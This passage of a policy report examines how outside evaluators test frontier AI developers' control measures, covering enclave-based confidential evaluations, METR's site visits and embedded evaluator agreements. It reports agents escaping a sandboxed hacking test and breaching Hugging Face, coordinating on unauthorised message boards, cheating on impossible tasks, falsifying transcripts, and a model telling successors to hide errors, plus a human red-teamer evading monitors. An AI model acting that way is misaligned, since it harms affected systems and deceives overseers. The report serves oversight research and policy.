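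Google's role weakens the guarantee considerably. An enclave is meant to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together against them. Here Google was the cloud company, but it also owned the model and was the party from which AVERI was hiding its prompts. This was reasonable for a first pilot, but a government with classified questions would want someone other than the developer to provide the machine and check the attestation.

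### CAISI's agreement with OpenMined

CAISI and OpenMined are also working together on confidential evaluations and plan to use PySyft. NIST announced their agreement on 27 March in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The announcement gives national security as one possible reason for confidentiality, but its examples of what to measure are the effects of AI on workers and productivity, and it does not mention control measures.

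The announcement gives no timetable, names no AI developer and reports no test. There is no public record of a result since then, but this is weak evidence that nothing has happened, because CAISI later stopped publishing its research. Even if the work is going well, a developer would have to agree to put its model in an enclave.

### What one prototype cost to run

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge measured the cost of an enclave test in more detail in *Attestable Audits* (2025). They used Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which at the time ran models on ordinary processors instead of GPUs. They tested an open-weight Llama model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to use less memory, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations.

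| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four cores without an enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU without an enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it doubled the cost because the researchers had to rent a larger machine. Most of the remaining difference came from the lack of a GPU. By the prices in the table, inference in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 times is for ordinary processors without an enclave.

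An agent that produced 100,000 tokens in one run would need about 15 hours in this enclave, compared with about eight minutes on the GPU. The price of $5.80 would be affordable, but the run time would rule out most control evaluations.

Compression also reduced accuracy on general knowledge questions, from 58.9% for the uncompressed model to 51.4% for the compressed one in the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues suggest compressing the model inside an enclave, which can then issue an attestation linking the compressed version to the original. The attestation would prove where the tested model came from, but not that the two versions behave alike.

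### GPUs and large models

GPU enclaves avoid most of this slowdown, but estimates of what remains differ. Trask and colleagues put it below 5%, citing a 2023 Nvidia blog post rather than their own test. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that throughput on the kind of hardware used in the Gemini pilot fell by 17.7% for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 21.1% for one with 30 billion. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, gives a loss of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and almost none for one with 70 billion.

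Even the worst of these figures would be tolerable. A 21% loss of throughput would extend the 25 days needed for 3,000 trials to about 32. A team with a month before release would miss its deadline by a day or two unless it rented more machines.

Model size is a bigger problem. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter needs at least thirteen H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. The pilots in 2024 and 2026 used one. Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of processors, helps because several can work together inside one protected environment. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes groups of one, two, four or eight, and finds that the processors themselves run at almost full speed. Eight of the largest together have roughly 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model and run it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell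 GPUs* (2026) found a slowdown of under 1% on one well-configured processor. The slowdown was 10% to 13% when eight trained a model together, because they had to encrypt the data passing between them.

In these larger systems, attestation does not yet cover every component that manages the links between Blackwell processors. Models that need several servers are a harder problem, and Trask and colleagues list such clusters as future work. The 2024 team warned that the timing of traffic between processors might reveal something about a model's design.

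### How far each side has to trust the hardware

Researchers have found weaknesses in several kinds of enclave hardware. Each side therefore has to trust that the manufacturer is honest, that the machine has the latest fixes and that nobody is keeping a flaw secret. A user can reject an attestation from a machine with outdated firmware, but this protects only against known flaws.

If an enclave failed, an evaluator could write new test questions, but a government could not replace a leaked classified fact, and a developer could not make stolen weights secret again. Schnabl and colleagues point out that running the same test on hardware from different manufacturers makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe, because a single broken enclave could leak them. A developer would probably also want guards, contracts and limits on physical access, as it would for an ordinary server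 holding its weights.

Isaac and colleagues expect enclaves to be useful for sensitive tests by government bodies. Encryption alone would not make a commercial server an approved place for classified material, but an enclave could go inside a government's approved facility. There it would mainly hide the model's weights from the government, which could make a developer more willing to let a copy of the model leave the company.

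### What an enclave gives a control evaluation

An enclave can meet some of the seven requirements for a control evaluation very well, but others depend on people and systems outside it.

| Requirement | What an enclave can provide | What the testers would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Model version in use | A hash of the exact weights | Proof that the company's agents use the same weights |
| Real safeguards | Space for the company's monitoring software | The settings in daily use, and the human reviewers |
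| Realistic code, tools and permissions | Space for a simulated workplace | Live systems and outside services |
| Worst-case behaviour | Attack prompts that the developer cannot see | A model modified for the red team |
| Runs and transcripts | As many runs as the hardware can handle | Agreement on who may read the transcripts |
| Containment | No outside connection except for agreed output | A way to watch the agent during a run |
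| Freedom to report | A signed record of what ran | A contractual right to publish |

Attestation could show that the monitor a company uses every day is the one that passed the test, which is hard to establish in any other way. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, a customer can check that the model answering a question is the one that auditors tested. A company could similarly run its internal agents and monitors in enclaves, and testers could compare the hashes of these systems with those from the test. The company would have to rebuild much of its internal infrastructure to do this.

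Fine-tuning raises a similar problem of proof, because a red team that asks a developer to fine-tune a model cannot normally check the work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that the company train the model on its usual machines and record evidence as it goes. The client can then have an enclave repeat selected parts of the training to check them. Since most of the training happens outside the enclave, the enclave would not hide the red team's training data from the developer.

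Using an enclave as a sandbox requires more caution, because an enclave keeps outsiders from looking in but doesn't by itself keep the agent from getting out. Software inside the enclave can block outside connections, but the encryption also prevents security staff from seeing what the agent is doing. AISI detected its July incident by watching network traffic and then reading transcripts. An alarm system would have to run inside the enclave and have permission to send a warning out. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could halt automatically if a model tried to alter its own test environment. Their design takes its measurements as the software loads, so this would need further checks during the run.

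### Why a list of questions fits more easily

The Gemini tests worked partly because the two sides' secrets were easy to separate. The evaluator owned the prompts, Google owned the weights, and sending the answers to the evaluator exposed neither. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave-based computing, describes a similar arrangement in which the auditor supplies a dataset and the code to run it, and receives only the results.

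A transcript from a control evaluation mixes both sides' secrets. A few lines could contain the government's attack, the company's source code and the monitor's verdict. Sharing the transcript with the government would reveal the code and how the monitor behaves, while sharing it with the company would reveal the attack. The two sides could agree to release only the number of attacks caught, but then nobody could check what that number means.

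Testers need to read transcripts because agents can get a result in ways the test designer did not intend. NIST describes evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how its designers built it, and advises evaluators to actively look for it. In a control evaluation, a monitor might appear to catch an attack when it had reacted to a harmless oddity in the simulation. Checking long runs this way is laborious, so UK AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and compare their interpretation with the transcript.

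Red teams also revise their tests repeatedly, and new code needs new approval. Preparation and approval took almost 27 minutes in the 2024 pilot. At that pace, 50 revisions would take everyone more than 22 hours, and the pilot's test was much simpler than a control evaluation. The red team could save time by having a general test program approved once, then loading each new set of attacks as data. New tools for the agent would still need approval because they are code. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online together. They add that even without this burden, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to build custom tools or repeat failed tests.

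The method for hiding secret code is also less suitable for agents. It relies on a list of approved operations that cannot send data anywhere. This works for the mathematics inside a model, but agents have to run programs and exchange data with other systems. The two sides would have to inspect each of those connections.

### Putting the whole workplace inside

One possible answer is to put the agent, the monitor and a simulated workplace into the same enclave, so that the agent could use its tools without any outside connection. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system with some of these parts, in which a monitor with 8 billion parameters supervised other models of about the same size on a single H100. It shows that a monitor and the model it supervises can share an enclave, although the system was not a control evaluation and its models were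 tiny by frontier standards.

A capable model might recognise that the workplace is simulated, which is also a weakness of AISI's simulated company. The developer could make the workplace more convincing by supplying real code and old messages, and might be more willing to do so if the hardware hid them from the government. The company's human reviewers cannot work inside a processor, so the enclave would have to show them the alarms and the actions that triggered them. They would then see the government's attacks. The government could limit this exposure by requiring the reviewers to hold security clearances, but it would then be testing a hand-picked group instead of whoever is normally on duty.

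A program inside the enclave could remove source code, classified details and other agreed secrets from the transcripts before releasing them for inspection. The two sides would have to agree on the filter in advance, and it might remove the passage that explains a failure or leave in something sensitive. A few people from each side could check the full transcripts, as AISI and Anthropic arranged for their investigation of Mythos 5. Keeping the secrets safe would then depend on those people as well as on the hardware.

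Complete secrecy may not be desirable. A company cannot repair its monitor properly if it knows only that 12 of 300 attacks got through. The government eventually has to reveal enough about the attacks for engineers to fix the problem, and must then prepare new ones for the next test.

### A narrower test that would fit

An enclave could already be useful for testing a monitor on recorded transcripts. The government would supply a secret collection of transcripts, including staged attacks and ordinary work, and the company would supply its monitor with its usual settings. The enclave would release only the number of attacks the monitor flagged and its false alarm rate. The test is effectively a list of questions with known answers, so it is much more like the Gemini tests than a live control evaluation.

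The government could reuse the collection for other companies because none of them would have seen it. A monitor is also often smaller than the agent it supervises, which would make the hardware easier to provide. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 pilot tried this.

Like any replay, the test would be limited because the recorded agent cannot react to the monitor and nobody at the company has to respond to an alarm.

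## METR's visits to developers in 2026

Testers who visit a company can see its staff and safeguards at work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, made several such visits in 2026. It has evaluated models with developers since 2023. Donations fund its work, and it takes no payment for its assessments, but companies give it free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research.

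Like AISI and CAISI, METR has no legal power to enter a company, so it depends on invitations. But it publishes much more about its visits than either government body, including the questions it agreed to answer and what the company removed from its report. METR's visits are therefore the best public evidence of what a government could learn from a few days or weeks inside a developer. A government visit would differ somewhat, because the government might bring secrets of its own and would have to handle freedom-of-information requests.

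### The exercise at four companies

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk that agents working inside the companies might escape human control. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and explained how they used and monitored agents. They also privately told METR about incidents. Neal & Leroy, a law firm that advised METR on the agreements, says METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one about all four. METR published the public report on 19 May. The private reports let METR tell a company about a weakness without revealing it to the company's rivals.

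METR ran its own benchmarks and studied how misleading a model's written reasoning can be. On other points it relied on the companies, which stated that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR expected monitoring to work largely because the models had to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, where a monitor could read it. The companies' statement matters because a monitor would learn much less from that reasoning if training had taught a model to make it merely look harmless.

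METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. The companies' monitors had caught many harmful acts but varied in quality.

The three-week visit to Anthropic was the part of the exercise most like a control evaluation. A METR researcher acted as a hostile agent on the company's internal systems and got past some of its monitors with modest effort. METR does not conclude that a current model could do the same, because a model would have had to plan the attack in reasoning that the monitors could read. Nobody was monitoring the researcher's notes, which METR thinks would have given the researcher away almost immediately.

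Using a person as the attacker avoids the need to contain a hostile agent, but it makes the result harder to interpret. The researcher may have been a better attacker than any current model, and the monitors lacked their most useful source of information. Both make the monitors look weaker than they would be against a current model. Repeating the test with a model instructed to attack would show how large this effect is. METR's summary describes no similar test at the other three companies.

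### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The second exercise ran from 12 August to 29 October and covered only Anthropic. METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research but did not test its safeguards. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main estimate, which is that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

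Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, and forecasts for future models. METR also interviewed staff and used informal polls of employees. Anthropic referred to its unreleased models by code names different from its internal ones. Three of those models finished training between July and October, so a control evaluation that began in mid-August with the newest finished model could have been two models behind by the end of the exercise.

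*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's report, includes METR's statement of the terms on secrecy, which are unusually clear. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, but conceded that the public would still have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

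thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions include METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and this is now one of the hardest of its conclusions for anyone else to check.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions. He argues that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He also says the exercise is separate from the company's plan for embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working inside a developer for weeks or months.

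The access did let METR correct the public record. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other internal data, and judged that the public version understated the acceleration. An outsider with only the public version could not have established this. A government visitor could likewise compare a company's public claims about its monitors with its internal records.

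### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in an environment that should have had no internet access. The models got online and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model, running with reduced safeguards, accounted for most of the activity.

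On 29 July, OpenAI agreed terms for an outside review, and three reviewers started work on its premises that evening. Two were METR staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. The third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, working under contract to METR. The reviewers had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, partly to fill gaps they had found in the data, and they spent six days there in total.

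Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions they had agreed to answer:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they concealed their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour.

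OpenAI added the last question. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

OpenAI also set the dates the review covered. The agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the records came from 7 to 13 July, the dates Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives for the period. According to OpenAI, agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May and compromised more of its infrastructure after 13 July, but the reviewers investigated neither.

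### What the reviewers had to work with

OpenAI gave the reviewers a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. The reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for any further data.

At first, the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could not tell from this sample what share of the agents on the board stayed out of the attack. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. The reviewers checked this set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in the set accounted for well over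 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of it.

People could not have read all the transcripts in the time available. Many ran to millions of tokens (the units of text a model processes, each about three-quarters of a word). If the average was five million tokens, the set held almost five billion words, which would take one person reading 250 words a minute more than 160 working years. The reviewers gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Assuming the same average length, the increase cut the time for one pass through the transcripts from nearly three hours to about 16 minutes.

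One of the AI agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The reviewers had particular reason for caution because about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were GPT-5.6 Sol. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected one.

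A government could reduce this risk by using another company's model, but the developer would then have to let a competitor's model process its transcripts. An open-weight model running on the developer's premises would avoid that problem, though it might be worse at analyzing them.

### What they established

The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most seemed to be looking for information about the program that scored their work. Agents often wrote that they were acting outside their task, but the reviewers found none that had tried to alert a human.

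The test's design probably contributed. ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark OpenAI was using, estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, and AISI suspects that some agents did the same in its own July incident.

The reviewers could not test whether the research model behind most of the attack would do the same thing again, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The reviewers found only small, obvious falsifications but could not rule out subtler ones.

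The METR team did not assess why OpenAI's safeguards had failed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* addresses that question, and the company says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated its key findings. The team did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

OpenAI paid METR no fee but gave it free use of its models. The reviewers estimate that they used about $400,000 worth in six days. At those prices, a similar review would use 4% of CAISI's annual budget.

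OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the reviewers' report. It let them quote only 30 passages of raw reasoning, down from more than 100 in their private version, so they paraphrased others. They could still say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description, and they reported that it had not, except where noted.

The reviewers also admit that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but the admission shows that a company can influence a report without asking for any changes. A government that relies on voluntary access would feel the same pressure.

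On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI's terms as extremely restrictive. The reader called for reviewers to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents. The criticism is fair about the scope, which left out the questions most useful for judging OpenAI's safeguards, but less fair about the data, because OpenAI supplied much more of it when the reviewers asked.

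### The investigation of Anthropic's incidents

METR is also investigating the four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems during cyber tests. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, Anthropic described the terms of the investigation on 9 September. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. Legal IT Insider's *When AI crosses the line* reports that METR can also send new prompts to the models.

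These terms are broader than OpenAI's. METR can look for earlier signs of the same behaviour and try to reproduce it instead of relying on records alone. The preparations had already revealed Anthropic's fourth incident. The eight weeks following the announcement ended on 4 November, but METR appears not to have published any findings by late November.

The investigation may reveal less about how Anthropic controls the agents its employees use. Anthropic says the cyber evaluations in its original disclosure ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems, so the monitors and permissions there may differ from those that cover the company's everyday work.

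### Reviewing evidence and running new tests

METR mostly used these visits to review evidence the developer already held, such as transcripts, internal data and staff recollections. A control evaluation requires new tests with staged attacks.

It is hard to calculate a monitor's miss rate from a review, because nobody knows how many harmful acts took place. Suppose a monitor caught 40 harmful acts and reviewers found another 10 in old transcripts. The monitor seems to have missed 10 of 50, or 20%. But if the reviewers found only half of what it missed, it actually missed 20 of 60, or 33%. This is a realistic worry, since the automated search for falsified transcripts at OpenAI overlooked several cases that the reviewers knew about. A new test avoids this problem because the red team knows exactly how many harmful acts it staged.

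A review can also show that a company's evidence is too weak for its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) published an assessment of the part of Anthropic's February risk report covering automated research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that had problems with its sample size and framing. The review identified where Anthropic needed better evidence, but METR could not produce that evidence by reading the report more closely.

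Incident reviews can reveal behaviour that staged tests miss because the red team had not thought of it. A red team that stages attacks by one agent at a time, for example, would learn little about how a company's safeguards handle hundreds of agents working together. Testers could use what happened at OpenAI to design new tests involving large groups of agents.

The monitoring test at Anthropic and the Hugging Face review met different parts of the seven requirements for a control evaluation. (The study of Anthropic's research speed did not test safeguards, and the incident investigation has no published results to judge.)

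| Requirement | Monitoring test at Anthropic | Hugging Face review at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model version in use | A researcher took the model's place | Records of the models involved, but no access to the main one |
| Real safeguards | Some of the company's own monitors | Outside the agreed scope |
| Realistic code, tools and permissions | Anthropic's internal systems | Real events, but in a hacking test, not everyday work |
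| Worst-case behaviour | Deliberate attacks by a person | Serious misbehaviour that nobody had staged |
| Runs and transcripts | A search for weaknesses, with no miss rate in METR's summary | About 1,300 transcripts, but no new runs of the main model |
| Containment | No hostile agent to contain | Main model switched off |
| Freedom to report | General findings in public; a private report for the company | OpenAI could redact; reviewers could say whether it had removed anything important |

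The Anthropic test came much closer to a control evaluation. It mainly lacked a hostile model and repeated trials, and a visit of the same length could include both. Even the six days at OpenAI would have been enough for 300 two-hour trials, run ten at a time, if the company had agreed to the tests and prepared for them. The agreed scope limited testing more than time did. METR has since proposed terms for developers to give it the evidence it needs to assess their controls.

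Developers also need to know that their visitors can keep secrets. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense, as METR (2026) disclosed in August. In May, attackers probed METR's public-facing systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

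Keeping the records on the developer's premises reduces the damage that a breach of the visitors' systems could do, but it also limits the work visitors can do after they leave. While off the premises, Wijk and colleagues added an episode to their report about an agent that seemed ready to sacrifice its own task to help the others. They could not confirm whether it had done so.

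## Evaluators embedded at OpenAI and Anthropic

Each of METR's visits covered a fixed subject and ended within three months. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. OpenAI announced its first four agreements in November, on narrower terms. Anthropic has named Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. None of these evaluators is a government body, but the agreements show what a developer will accept from outsiders who stay for weeks or months.

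### The September pledges

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to pace the development of AI, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Anthropic says the evaluators would be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge the same day, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Altman promised "employee-like access".

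The companies also made promises about publication. Amodei said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", as Reuters reported. Later that month OpenAI set out four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time to fix findings before publication.

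Together, these promises give evaluators both an employee's access to internal code and messages and an outside tester's freedom to publish. Companies normally keep the two apart. Employees' contracts stop them from publishing what they read, while outside testers can often publish but see much less. An evaluator with both could reveal more about a company than almost anyone who works there, so the companies were always likely to want to limit one or the other.

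At the end of September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that evaluators need embedded access. It pointed out that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

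### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internals to learn why it acts as it does.

| Assessor | Subject | Team and time | Access |
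|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, code, reasoning, monitoring systems, chosen staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour during training; a test of monitors, agreed only provisionally | First phase covers one training run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
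| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests, old transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Interpretability researchers | Internal models and systems |

Apollo's team is the largest commitment with a stated size, at about 500 person-days (six people for four months). The three reviewers who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach contributed at most 18. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of their successors. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes a precedent for the concern about successors. OpenAI reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions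 advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

Apollo will assess four claims:

- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The last claim is the most relevant to control, because many monitors rely on that reasoning. The claim about internal use will be the hardest to establish, because any sample of transcripts could miss one that disproves it. Apollo has access only to agreed models and periods, so it can at most report that it found no subversion in the records it saw and estimate how much of the activity those records covered.

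METR's first assessment concerns OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR will look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and it decides for itself what to investigate within that run. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones reported.

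OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitors again, following an earlier stress test. This is the closest thing in the announcement to a control evaluation, since most of the other work concerns the models' alignment.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will review how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task). The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access.

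Goodfire's role is closer to technical help than to an outside check. It will monitor training runs, help debug them, and share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

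### Scope, workspace and disputes

OpenAI groups its rules for the assessments under six headings. The assessors' own announcements show how most of the rules work in practice.

OpenAI and the assessor agree on the scope of the work before it starts. In Apollo's case, the scope covers specific claims, models and evaluation periods. OpenAI may withhold information because providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because the data could be unfavourable to it, according to UA.News. Transluce can ask for more access during its work. OpenAI decides on each request, and Transluce will publish its requests, OpenAI's decisions and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

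Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a security concern is real or an excuse without seeing the material. The published list of refusals is therefore the more useful protection. If OpenAI declined to show Transluce a set of tests, readers would at least know not to rely on any conclusion about those tests.

The assessors work on site, in an environment that OpenAI provides. Transluce will have temporary workspace at the company and will use OpenAI's devices and infrastructure. It can also run some of its own tools and tests on the models available to it. OpenAI pays for the computing power but pays nothing to Transluce or its staff.

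Last summer, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its internal monitoring. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises". They could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Reuters reported in October that the developers had since discussed a similar rule for embedded teams, under which employees would watch the evaluators work.

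Escorts and captive laptops make it much harder for a visitor to carry secrets to a rival. In a control evaluation, they may also let the developer see the staged attacks before the testers run them. To prevent this, the developer could choose escorts from outside the team that runs the monitor and restrict who can inspect the visitors' devices until the test ends. Its security staff could still check that no secrets leave the building.

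If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce starts with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee. The committee's members are more detached from the business than the executives are, but every stage of the process is within OpenAI. If the committee sides with the company, Transluce's remaining option is to tell the public about the limits on its work.

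### Company attestation

Employees often know things that aren't documented, such as which alarms their colleagues routinely ignore. Under OpenAI's rules, Apollo's embedded evaluators cannot publish information based on conversations with staff unless Apollo can establish it independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement, called a company attestation. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

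Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor does not cover one group of agents. Apollo could check the monitor's records, and if they show the gap, it can report it without an attestation. If Apollo has no access to those records, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said.

Such a rule is reasonable because the engineer may be mistaken or may be describing a fault that a colleague has already fixed. Readers can also rely more on a formal statement than on an anonymous remark, and the company can be held to it later. METR relied on similar statements from the four developers in its spring exercise.

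But the rule also gives the company some control over evidence that evaluators may have no other way to obtain. This matters less if Apollo has access to the monitor's code and logs, because it could then verify most of what it hears. Otherwise, Apollo would depend on OpenAI to confirm facts that embarrass OpenAI, and if OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only that it had declined.

OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An engineer who thinks managers are ignoring a weak monitor may be reluctant to raise it under those conditions.

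### Conflicts of interest and publication

OpenAI's protocol provides for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually stops someone who has seen one company's secrets from working for a rival until the secrets have lost some of their value. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. In the October talks, developers discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

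Such limits could cause problems because few people do this work. METR was working at both OpenAI and Anthropic in August. An evaluator could assign a separate team to each company, but then nobody would see both sets of safeguards first-hand, which would make it harder to tell which company's monitors are better.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI receives the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may tell readers if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Under similar terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable.

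These terms are better than those for the summer monitoring review. OpenAI received a 61-page report from that review, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose that it had done so. The reviewers of the Hugging Face breach, who were at OpenAI during some of the same weeks, did have that right. OpenAI therefore had no fixed policy at the time, and each team had to negotiate its own terms.

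Transluce's agreement prevents it from publishing any results about models that are for internal use only, and it is examining at least one such model. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, but the public will learn only about released models. The same rule would badly weaken a control evaluation that tested the monitors around a company's own agents. Those agents may well run on an internal model, in which case the testers could not publish their most important result.

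### Anthropic, Faculty and Accenture

Anthropic first chose a commercial evaluator, Faculty, which is Accenture's specialist AI business. Faculty will lead the work, and Anthropic will pay for it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits, which would use their own money.

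Anthropic and Accenture already had a partnership, announced in December 2025, under which they run a joint business group. Accenture therefore has reasons beyond Faculty's fee to stay on good terms with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. American law similarly bars financial auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit.

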